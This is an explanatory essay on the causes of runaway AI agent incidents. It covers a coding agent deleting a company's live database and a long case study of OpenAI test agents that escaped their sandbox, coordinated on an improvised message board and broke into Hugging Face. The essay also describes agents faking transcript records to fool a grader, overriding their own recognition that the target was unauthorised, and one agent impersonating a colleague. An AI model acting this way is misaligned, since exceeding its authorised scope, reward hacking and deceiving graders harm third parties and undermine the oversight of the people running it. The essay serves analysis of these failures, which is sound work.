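# What causes runaway AI incidents: agent design, developer negligence or the models themselves

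## What a runaway incident is and how it has been explained

In a runaway AI incident, an AI agent acts outside the scope its operator intended, without a human directing it to. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. Companies use agents to write code, handle email, search the web and test computer security. In 2025 and 2026, some of these agents deleted live databases, left their test environments or broke into other organisations' systems. People who have studied the incidents disagree about whether to blame the design of agents, the companies that ran them, or habits the underlying models learned in training.

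An ordinary case shows how the disagreement arises. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access key for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the customer data. This also erased the backups.

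The model contributed to the incident by choosing a deletion when it could have stopped and asked. Its instructions ruled out destructive commands unless someone requested them, as Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. But the agent also had access to a key that could erase live data, and the backups were stored close to the original data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who had lost a live site and its database to a different coding agent, blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

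### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It only produces text, so it cannot delete a database on its own. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness writes a prompt describing the task, sends it to the model, reads a proposed action from the reply, runs that action, and puts the result into the next prompt. This cycle, called the agent loop, may repeat hundreds of times. The model keeps no memory from one prompt to the next, as Newport points out in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, so each prompt has to include the relevant history of the job.

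A tool is any program that the harness can run at the model's request, such as a command line, a web browser, a mail account or a payment system. How much damage a bad reply can do depends on which tools the harness can run. At PocketOS, the model wrote a deletion request as text, the harness sent it to the cloud provider, and the provider's system carried it out.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it in post-training so that it gives some kinds of response more often and other kinds less often. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a person or a program) scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The grader can reward only what it measures, so an agent may earn a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking.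 Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience*, compares it to a navigation device that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible, has no rule about staying on the road, and so might choose a route through a park.

Developers also run capability evaluations, which test what their models can do, including whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. These tests usually take place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from the internet and other outside systems. Developers sometimes relax a model's safeguards for them, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. OpenAI and Anthropic had both relaxed safeguards in the tests that led to their break-ins of summer 2026, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026).

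### What counts and what does not

The definition excludes deliberate misuse. If a person tells an agent to break into a company and it does, the agent has done what its operator wanted. The definition also excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from its operator. This is excluded because the attacker intended the result, even though the operator did not.

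Most recorded cases of agents doing real-world harm involved no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, including attacks, demonstrations and companies' own tests. An agent did real-world harm in 72 of them, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker, so software that searches for planted instructions would have found none.

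News reports are an unreliable guide to which events count as runaway incidents. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records after checking them against more detailed sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error. Agents' accounts of their own actions are no more reliable. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database and then misreported what it had done.

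Under this definition, an action can be a runaway incident even if nobody had forbidden it. The popular word "rogue", by contrast, implies that software independently decided to do something prohibited, as Higgins (2026) complains in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection during a test to look up answers instead of solving the problem. Whether or not a rule forbade this, it was a runaway incident because the testers had not meant it to happen and no person steered the model towards it.

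### Three explanations

The design explanation is that the agent loop itself causes runaway incidents. Its clearest advocate is Cal Newport, a computer scientist, who calls the loop "Ask → Act → Report". He argues that a language model produces plausible text, that plausible is a long way from acceptable, and that a harness which acts directly on such text will sooner or later do something nobody wanted, whoever is running it. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about agents that repair failing computer systems, told TechTarget that an agent can also compound its errors by making one wrong decision and then acting further on it. If the design explanation is right, the details of PocketOS's set-up hardly matter, because an incident would eventually have happened at some other company with a different set-up.

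According to the negligence explanation, the incidents happened because developers or deployers skipped precautions they should have taken. A deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work, and may have had no part in making the model. Higgins applies this explanation to OpenAI, whose agents he describes as unrestricted, and he thinks the word "rogue" excuses the company. Experts who spoke to Axios traced the summer's break-ins to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. In line with this explanation, Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, urges security teams to concentrate on what an agent has permission to reach. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat agents as independent actors, which Brinsa interprets as placing responsibility on the companies.

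The model-tendency explanation is that training gave the models dispositions, such as cheating to score well, and that these drive the incidents. A disposition here is only a regularity in behaviour, so the explanation does not require a model to be conscious or to resent anyone. It is most common among AI safety researchers, who had worried about reward hacking for years before 2026. Their best-known example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the attack for the evaluation group METR, reported that 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to communicate and formed teams to cheat (Techdirt, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, 2026). In an interview with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the journalist Ezra Klein observed that the agents never asked OpenAI's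 staff whether they wanted any of this (excerpted in Fowler, *Fragments*, 2026). Flaws in the sandbox explain how the agents could do it, but it is less clear that they explain why so many did.

In public debate, the design and negligence explanations usually appear together because supporters of both reject the idea that AI has developed a mind of its own and escaped human control. Newport blames the loop and also calls it "spectacularly negligent" to leave one running for days with hacking tools and no monitoring. Brinsa assigns responsibility to whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence, which includes both builders and operators.

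The two explanations still differ, since one faults what was built and the other how it was run. They disagree mainly about whether a careful company could run the same agent without an incident. Higgins thinks OpenAI had an easy solution, which was to disallow hacking and tell its agents to find information without entering private servers. Newport thinks this type of system "will inevitably act erratically". The PocketOS case suggests that an instruction alone, the simplest form of Higgins's remedy, may not be enough, because that agent had already been told not to run destructive commands. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach would have been a stronger form of the remedy, since the deletion could not then have gone through, whatever the model wrote.

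### Why this rather than that

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because a "why" question about one event can have several meanings. In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This could mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question but not the first. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast-class, which speakers usually leave unstated. An explanation that depends on such a comparison is called a contrastive explanation.

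Van Fraassen borrows another example, a fatal road accident, from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says the crash need not have happened if the driver could have seen round the bend. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and says the same about better brakes. Because each holds fixed what the other varies, van Fraassen concludes that in a certain sense the answers cannot be combined. He still requires a factor to be causally relevant before somebody's interests can single it out as "the cause".

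Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a more usable test, in which a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another when it is present in the case that went wrong and nothing corresponding to it is present in the comparison case. He notes that this is the logic of a controlled experiment. Suppose there is a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India and not other countries that also had a drought. The comparison matters in practice because a full list of causes may include many that are also present when nothing goes wrong. If a car is belching black smoke, such a list will not help the owner much, because many of the causes also make the car run. Similarly, the readiness to work around an obstacle without asking anyone led to PocketOS losing its data,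 but it is also a large part of what people buy a coding agent for.

Each of the three explanations answers a different contrast:

- **Why did this system misbehave when AlphaFold never has?** AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and no language model chooses actions for it in a loop. The contrast therefore points to design. It is a loose one, though, because AlphaFold also has no access to anybody's cloud account. Lipton himself leaves open how to handle comparisons that differ in several ways at once.
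- **Why did this run do harm when a monitored run would not have?** Both runs contain the same model and the same loop, so neither of those can be the answer, and the missing supervision can. This points to negligence. The difficulty is that the monitored run is usually hypothetical, and someone has to argue that the monitor would have noticed in time. Nine seconds is not long.
- **Why did one model cross the line when another in the same setting did not?** With the harness and the surroundings held fixed, what remains is whatever training put into the models, so this points to tendencies. But the comparison is blind to any tendency the two models share. If every current model had the same habit of cheating, they would all cross the line, and the habit would look like a property of the design. Finding it would take a different comparison, for example between earlier and later stages of one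 model's training.

People tend to choose the contrast that suits their work. Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security start-up Armadin, described a simple hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The agent tried to break out of the virtual machine that hosted the exercise because it reasoned that this might give it access to the flag. Peña says in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that his team learned it had to add guardrails, rules of engagement and context. The team could change those things, but it could not retrain the model and did not want to stop using agents.

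The choice of contrast may depend on interests, but whether a given factor made a difference does not, and an experiment can sometimes settle it. Wang and colleagues rebuild a reported incident offline in two copies that are identical except for the hazard that the report blames, such as a test program that shares a database with the live site. They run the same model many times in both copies and compare how often harm follows:

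τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

If τ is above zero, the hazard made a difference for that model. Showing this requires the copy without the hazard. To use an example van Fraassen repeats, nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, but this is not evidence that the vitamin C did anything. Similarly, finding an agent loop in every runaway incident does not by itself show that the loop caused the incidents. A positive τ for a shared database also does not rule out the loop or the model as causes, since both copies contain them.

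## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability when the agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. No other runaway incident has left such a full public record. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page account (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the week of the attack from the agents' messages and transcripts. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period, from April to late July, and gives more detail on the damage.

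### The test and its missing safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Each task specifies a target program and a weakness in it, which the agent has to use to break into the program and retrieve a hidden flag as proof. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent would fail if it used any other weakness. The agents were also supposed to work alone, each in its own sandbox.

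About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The internal model is similar in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described both models as having "reduced cyber refusals", but neither was a "helpful-only" model, meaning one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

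For the test, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally detect and block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the system prompts that tell OpenAI's commercial agents to stay within bounds, and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before the harness runs them. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

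That left the sandbox, which had no direct connection to the internet. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package repository, a server that stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside. OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog's repository product, Artifactory. Agents in separate sandboxes shared this repository, which could reach the internet.

### From the first note to the outage

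The trouble started during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents had been writing stray files there since at least 20 April, but OpenAI counts this as the first message-board post. A day later other agents came across such notes and began adding their own. The login OpenAI had given them allowed this, so they did not have to break into anything.

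By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send internet requests through the repository, relying partly on information from the message board. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym used another flaw to make themselves administrators of the repository. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the repository as an improvised message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity knocked the repository offline late on 4 July.

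The outage got more attention than the alert had. Responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with software that let the agents run commands on the repository. They took the repository offline, blocked the flaw, reported it to JFrog and brought up a fresh copy on 6 July, incidentally erasing the message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Its own responders had described the board nine days earlier, but that information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

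### The attack, 7 to 13 July

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Within hours, agents found a new way to the internet through the rebuilt repository by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. By the following afternoon, some of them were leaving each other messages again.

The message board that proved important started a few hours later, late on 8 July. An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the task was impossible. The target program discarded the faulty code's output, so exploiting the specified weakness could never reveal the flag. The agent noticed that others were using the same repository and posted a request for ideas. One of the agents that joined wrote in its reasoning on finding the board, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the request, 53 agents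 had posted 1,188 messages.

By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used this board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up personal mailboxes, claimed tasks, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering with shared equipment. On the last day, some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. When PHASEONE10841 met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, it handed over its notes. The METR report calls the newcomer PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. This agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

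The agents' coordination was less orderly than a summary may suggest. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Several agents predicted when their sandboxes would next reset from patterns that turned out not to exist, and persuaded others to hurry their plans. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

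The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this activity in stages:

- **9 July.** Agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal's own platform stayed intact.
- **10 July.** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. For the rest of the day agents asked for access to private datasets, mostly without much success.
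- **11 July, early morning (UTC).** An agent discovered how to make a Hugging Face server disclose private files, including the company's own credentials. Once a second agent had reproduced this and posted it, hundreds of others dropped what they were doing and joined in.
- **11 July, about 16:00.** An agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours the agents went from there to administrator-level access across several of the company's server clusters.
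- **12 and 13 July.** Agents collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 700 agents took part, some only briefly. Together they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack.

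At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped simultaneously. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The investigators suspect that an outside process terminated the agents, since none had mentioned a shared deadline, but they could not identify the process. Activity was already much lower when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

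### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" that had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

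OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had reached any of its data.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI itself, regaining administrator access to the repository on 13 July. On 19 July, agents in another evaluation, which used a different unreleased model, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to get in again. Agents also gained full control of a research computing cluster that day. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring tool prompted an investigation, and staff began shutting down ExploitGym.

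At that point nobody at OpenAI had connected the alert with Hugging Face. Responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in and had come across the same account. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, eight days after the attack had ended and ten weeks after the first note in the repository.

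### The impossible tasks

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that set. Put another way, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, because it is not always easy to establish in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. Other tasks that no model has solved may only be very hard. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that OpenAI's models had failed to solve. The estimate may be too high, or models may have "solved" some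 of the impossible tasks by other routes, since OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct.

An agent with an impossible task would run out of legitimate ideas and start trying illegitimate ones. The tasks involved real software packages, so an obvious next step was to look for other versions of the software or for instructions on how to attack it. That search led agents to the package repository, where they were likely to find the board. The two episodes in May had begun in much the same way, with tasks that depended on files the agents could not reach.

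OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the board the more they reasoned, and it had let some of them reason far more than its commercial products allow.

Still, an impossible task was not enough to make an agent join. If OpenAI launched as few as 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents in total used the board. The true figures may differ, because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched or how it distributed them. Many of the agents that did not join may have run out of budget before they found anything.

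### What the agents were after

The agents had a way to cheat almost from the start, and within four hours they had one that worked on every task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any agent could calculate the answer to its task without breaking into anything.

They did not think this would be enough. Some had used their internet access to read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scorer would also read each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag through the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks. OpenAI concluded that "the agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

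This mistake explains a lot of otherwise puzzling activity. Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once the calculated flag had appeared in their transcripts, because they expected the scorer to find it there. They warned newcomers not to look at it. Most of the work on the board before the attack on Hugging Face went into three ways round the imagined check:

1. replacing the target program with an easier one that the specified weakness could open;
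2. falsifying the transcript, so that the flag seemed to have come from a legitimate attack;
3. tampering with the grading process itself.

The agents made some progress on altering their transcripts. Investigators examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found faked records of an agent's actions in at least 96 of them, about 7%. All the fakes they found were small tests, and they saw no sign that any agent had managed to erase something already in its transcript. Whenever agents gave a reason for wanting to alter transcripts, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

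Agents attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer, such as records of earlier ExploitGym runs or perhaps the scorer's code. This differs from OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. To check, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, allowing several reasons per agent.

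| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting at the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

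When limited to one main reason per agent, the system labeled the scorer as the reason for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's first account was therefore more incomplete than wrong. The labels are rough, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. They also note that the two leading reasons are hard to separate, since an agent might want another run's record either to copy its answer or to see how the scorer had treated it. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and joined hoping to find something useful.

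Some of the agents' actions were bad for their own scores. The board's projects needed volunteers for experiments that could crash an agent's sandbox or destroy its target program, either of which would almost certainly make it fail its task. Recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or nearly out of budget, and sometimes pressured them. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to give it up for an experiment until others persuaded it. It reasoned "Our own utility maybe already near zero" and concluded "Sacrifice rational."

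### Agents that refused

Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Such remarks seldom changed what an agent did next. In one case OpenAI described, an agent stopped short of running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

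But some agents refused. One saw on the board that others were running code on Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Another worked out that a different agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, and decided to keep away. A few went further and took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

Other agents objected to one tactic but went along with the rest. An agent with access to someone's email credentials considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the plan. The agent that vetoed the idea was probably the same one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

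Few agents refused to join the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part. At most about 50 stayed out, and some of those may just have been busy with something else. No agent is known to have alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for attempts to do so and found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one.

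### The limits of METR's inquiry

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth.

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board and the set of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts, which included reasoning traces. OpenAI initially provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents' transcripts were missing. OpenAI's own check found that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and the investigators could then match 99 of 100 randomly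 chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had. Their figures for the size of the board and the number of agents on it are therefore fairly reliable.

The investigators' account of what the agents were thinking and doing is less reliable, because many transcripts run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), too much for anyone to read in six days. Most of the reading was done by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless label, and the agent analysing it did not make clear that this was deceptive. An early search for deception missed the faked records entirely. The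 investigators did not catch Sol lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could examine and publish. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and they saw only one transcript from before the repository's rebuild on 6 July. OpenAI's own account is almost the only public source for May and June, including the decision to let the run continue after the alert. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. The investigators could not run the internal research model themselves because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

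OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed at most thirty word-for-word quotations from the reasoning traces. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader blamed OpenAI for these restrictions and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The reader thought lawmakers should consider requiring this access for incidents above a certain severity if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

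## The case that the agent loop is the cause

Cal Newport set out the design explanation in two essays in the summer of 2026. He wrote *Has AI Gone Rogue?* after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their agents had got into other people's systems, and *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* after OpenAI's technical report had prompted commentators to talk about secret societies of machines. Both essays start from the observation that many AI systems match or beat people at difficult work, yet nobody worries that they will hack a company. Newport thinks the agents that got into other people's systems differ from the rest in how their makers built them. He also accuses the companies of negligence and wants stringent liability for the damage, but both positions depend on his claim about design.

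### From prompt to action

In the loop that Newport describes, the harness prompts the model for a next step, carries it out and includes the result in a new prompt. Each prompt also has to cover everything relevant that has happened so far, so prompts tend to get longer with every turn. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and Newport adds that a cluttered prompt may confuse the model before it reaches that limit. To keep prompts short, a harness can replace the older history with a summary, which engineers call compaction, or start a second loop for one part of the job, with a short, fresh prompt, and pass only its result back to the first loop. The second loop can start a third, and so on.

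Newport originally explained the "agent swarms" in the Hugging Face attack as sub-loops of this kind, used to keep prompts tidy. After readers objected that OpenAI had launched thousands of separate agents, he added a correction on 1 September. He wrote that METR's report implied OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops that did little or no delegating. He also cited other commentators' point that the model was reportedly tuned towards cooperation, which made messages between the loops "somewhat expected".

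This correction weakens his argument. Nothing in a cycle of asking, acting and reporting would lead one agent to look for another. An explanation of why so many did has to include the shared repository, the impossible tasks and the model's training, none of which is part of the loop.

### Plausible text and acceptable acts

Newport argues that language models learn by guessing missing words in real texts, so they produce text that could plausibly have appeared among those texts. Plausible text is often unacceptable, as when a chatbot invents a quotation that sounds right. In his view, post-training narrows the gap between plausible and acceptable text, and works reasonably well for setting a chatbot's tone or blocking obviously dangerous questions, but is "much too crude" to instil a complicated sense of human norms. Because an agent loop turns each output into an act, he concludes that an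 agent built on a language model will behave erratically no matter who runs it.

Newport gives the example of a junior engineer whose boss asks them to break into a test server. The engineer would never steal the answers from somewhere else, because they understand that the point is to find out how secure the server is. For a language model, a plan to steal the answers may be a good continuation of the prompt. He suggests that the model's training texts may have included many riddles in which the right answer was to do something unexpected.

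The fourth premise seems clearly right, and it describes how agents differ from chatbots. A chatbot user can read a terrible suggestion and ignore it, but at PocketOS, nobody read the deletion request before the harness sent it.

The first premise leaves out reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever behaviour scored well. Newport treats post-training as a weak correction to a model's tendency to produce plausible text. He doesn't consider that it might add bad tendencies, which is the claim behind the model-tendency explanation.

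The Hugging Face agents probably also had the norm that the junior engineer has. Many wrote that the company's servers were outside their task, then attacked anyway. Newport discounts such passages because he doubts that a reasoning trace shows how a model arrived at its answer. But even if he is right, text expressing the norm was in the prompt history, and it rarely changed the next action. The agents seem more likely to have given the norm too little weight than to have failed to represent it.

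A reader commenting on the second essay raised a related objection. Newport describes a long run as "an extended game of actuated telephone", after the children's game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it is passed along. An agent also acts on each garbled message. The reader pointed out that the agents settled on a few technical goals and pursued them intelligently and persistently. About 700 of them attacked the same company, mostly for the same couple of reasons. If garbling were the full explanation, separate loops should have gone wrong in separate directions. The agents were reading each other's messages, so their errors shouldn't be expected to be independent, but it is still hard to see this behavior as accumulated noise.

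### Small error rates over many steps

Newport gives no figures for how quickly a long run goes wrong. The usual way to put numbers on it is to suppose that each step is acceptable with probability p, whatever happened before. Then the chance that all N steps are acceptable is

P(all acceptable) = p^N

At 99.9% per step, 1,000 steps all pass about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which the chance of a clean run falls to some level s:

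H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.999, H is about 693 steps. Raising p to 0.9999 makes H about ten times longer, so a small improvement in the model allows much longer runs. But companies launch many runs. If only one run in 10,000 does something unacceptable, a company that launches 20,000 independent runs still has about an 86% chance of at least one incident.

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes that the error rate is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects itself, but neither assumption holds in practice.

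They tested the first with a deliberately dull task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named a word each turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was producing clean runs less than half the time. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the history. The more errors a model's past turns contained, the more new ones it made. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and the best of those, GPT-5, managed over 2,100 steps in a single turn. These models date from 2025, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so nobody should rely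 on a particular value of p for current agents.

Research on more realistic tasks shows that agents correct some mistakes while others persist. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, general computer use and bioinformatics. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. One wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, so the errors were far from independent.

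Whether an agent recovered from its mistakes depended on the task and on feedback from the environment, not on which harness ran it. Coding agents were bad at noticing their mistakes but often recovered, because error messages and failed tests exposed what they had missed. This kind of feedback is better at catching incompetence than overreach, because an unwanted deletion returns no error message if it succeeds.

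Mistakes that produce no error message can affect many later steps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that high-level mistakes by computer-use agents spread undetected for a median of 17 steps, and that 60% surfaced only at the final step. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such mistakes spread. A wrong identifier or a missing filter enters the agent's working history early, and later steps reuse it as though it were correct.

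*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

They also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the history contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. So the loop's report step often put the relevant facts in the history, but the model then failed to use them. It is not obvious whether to call that a flaw in the loop or in the model.

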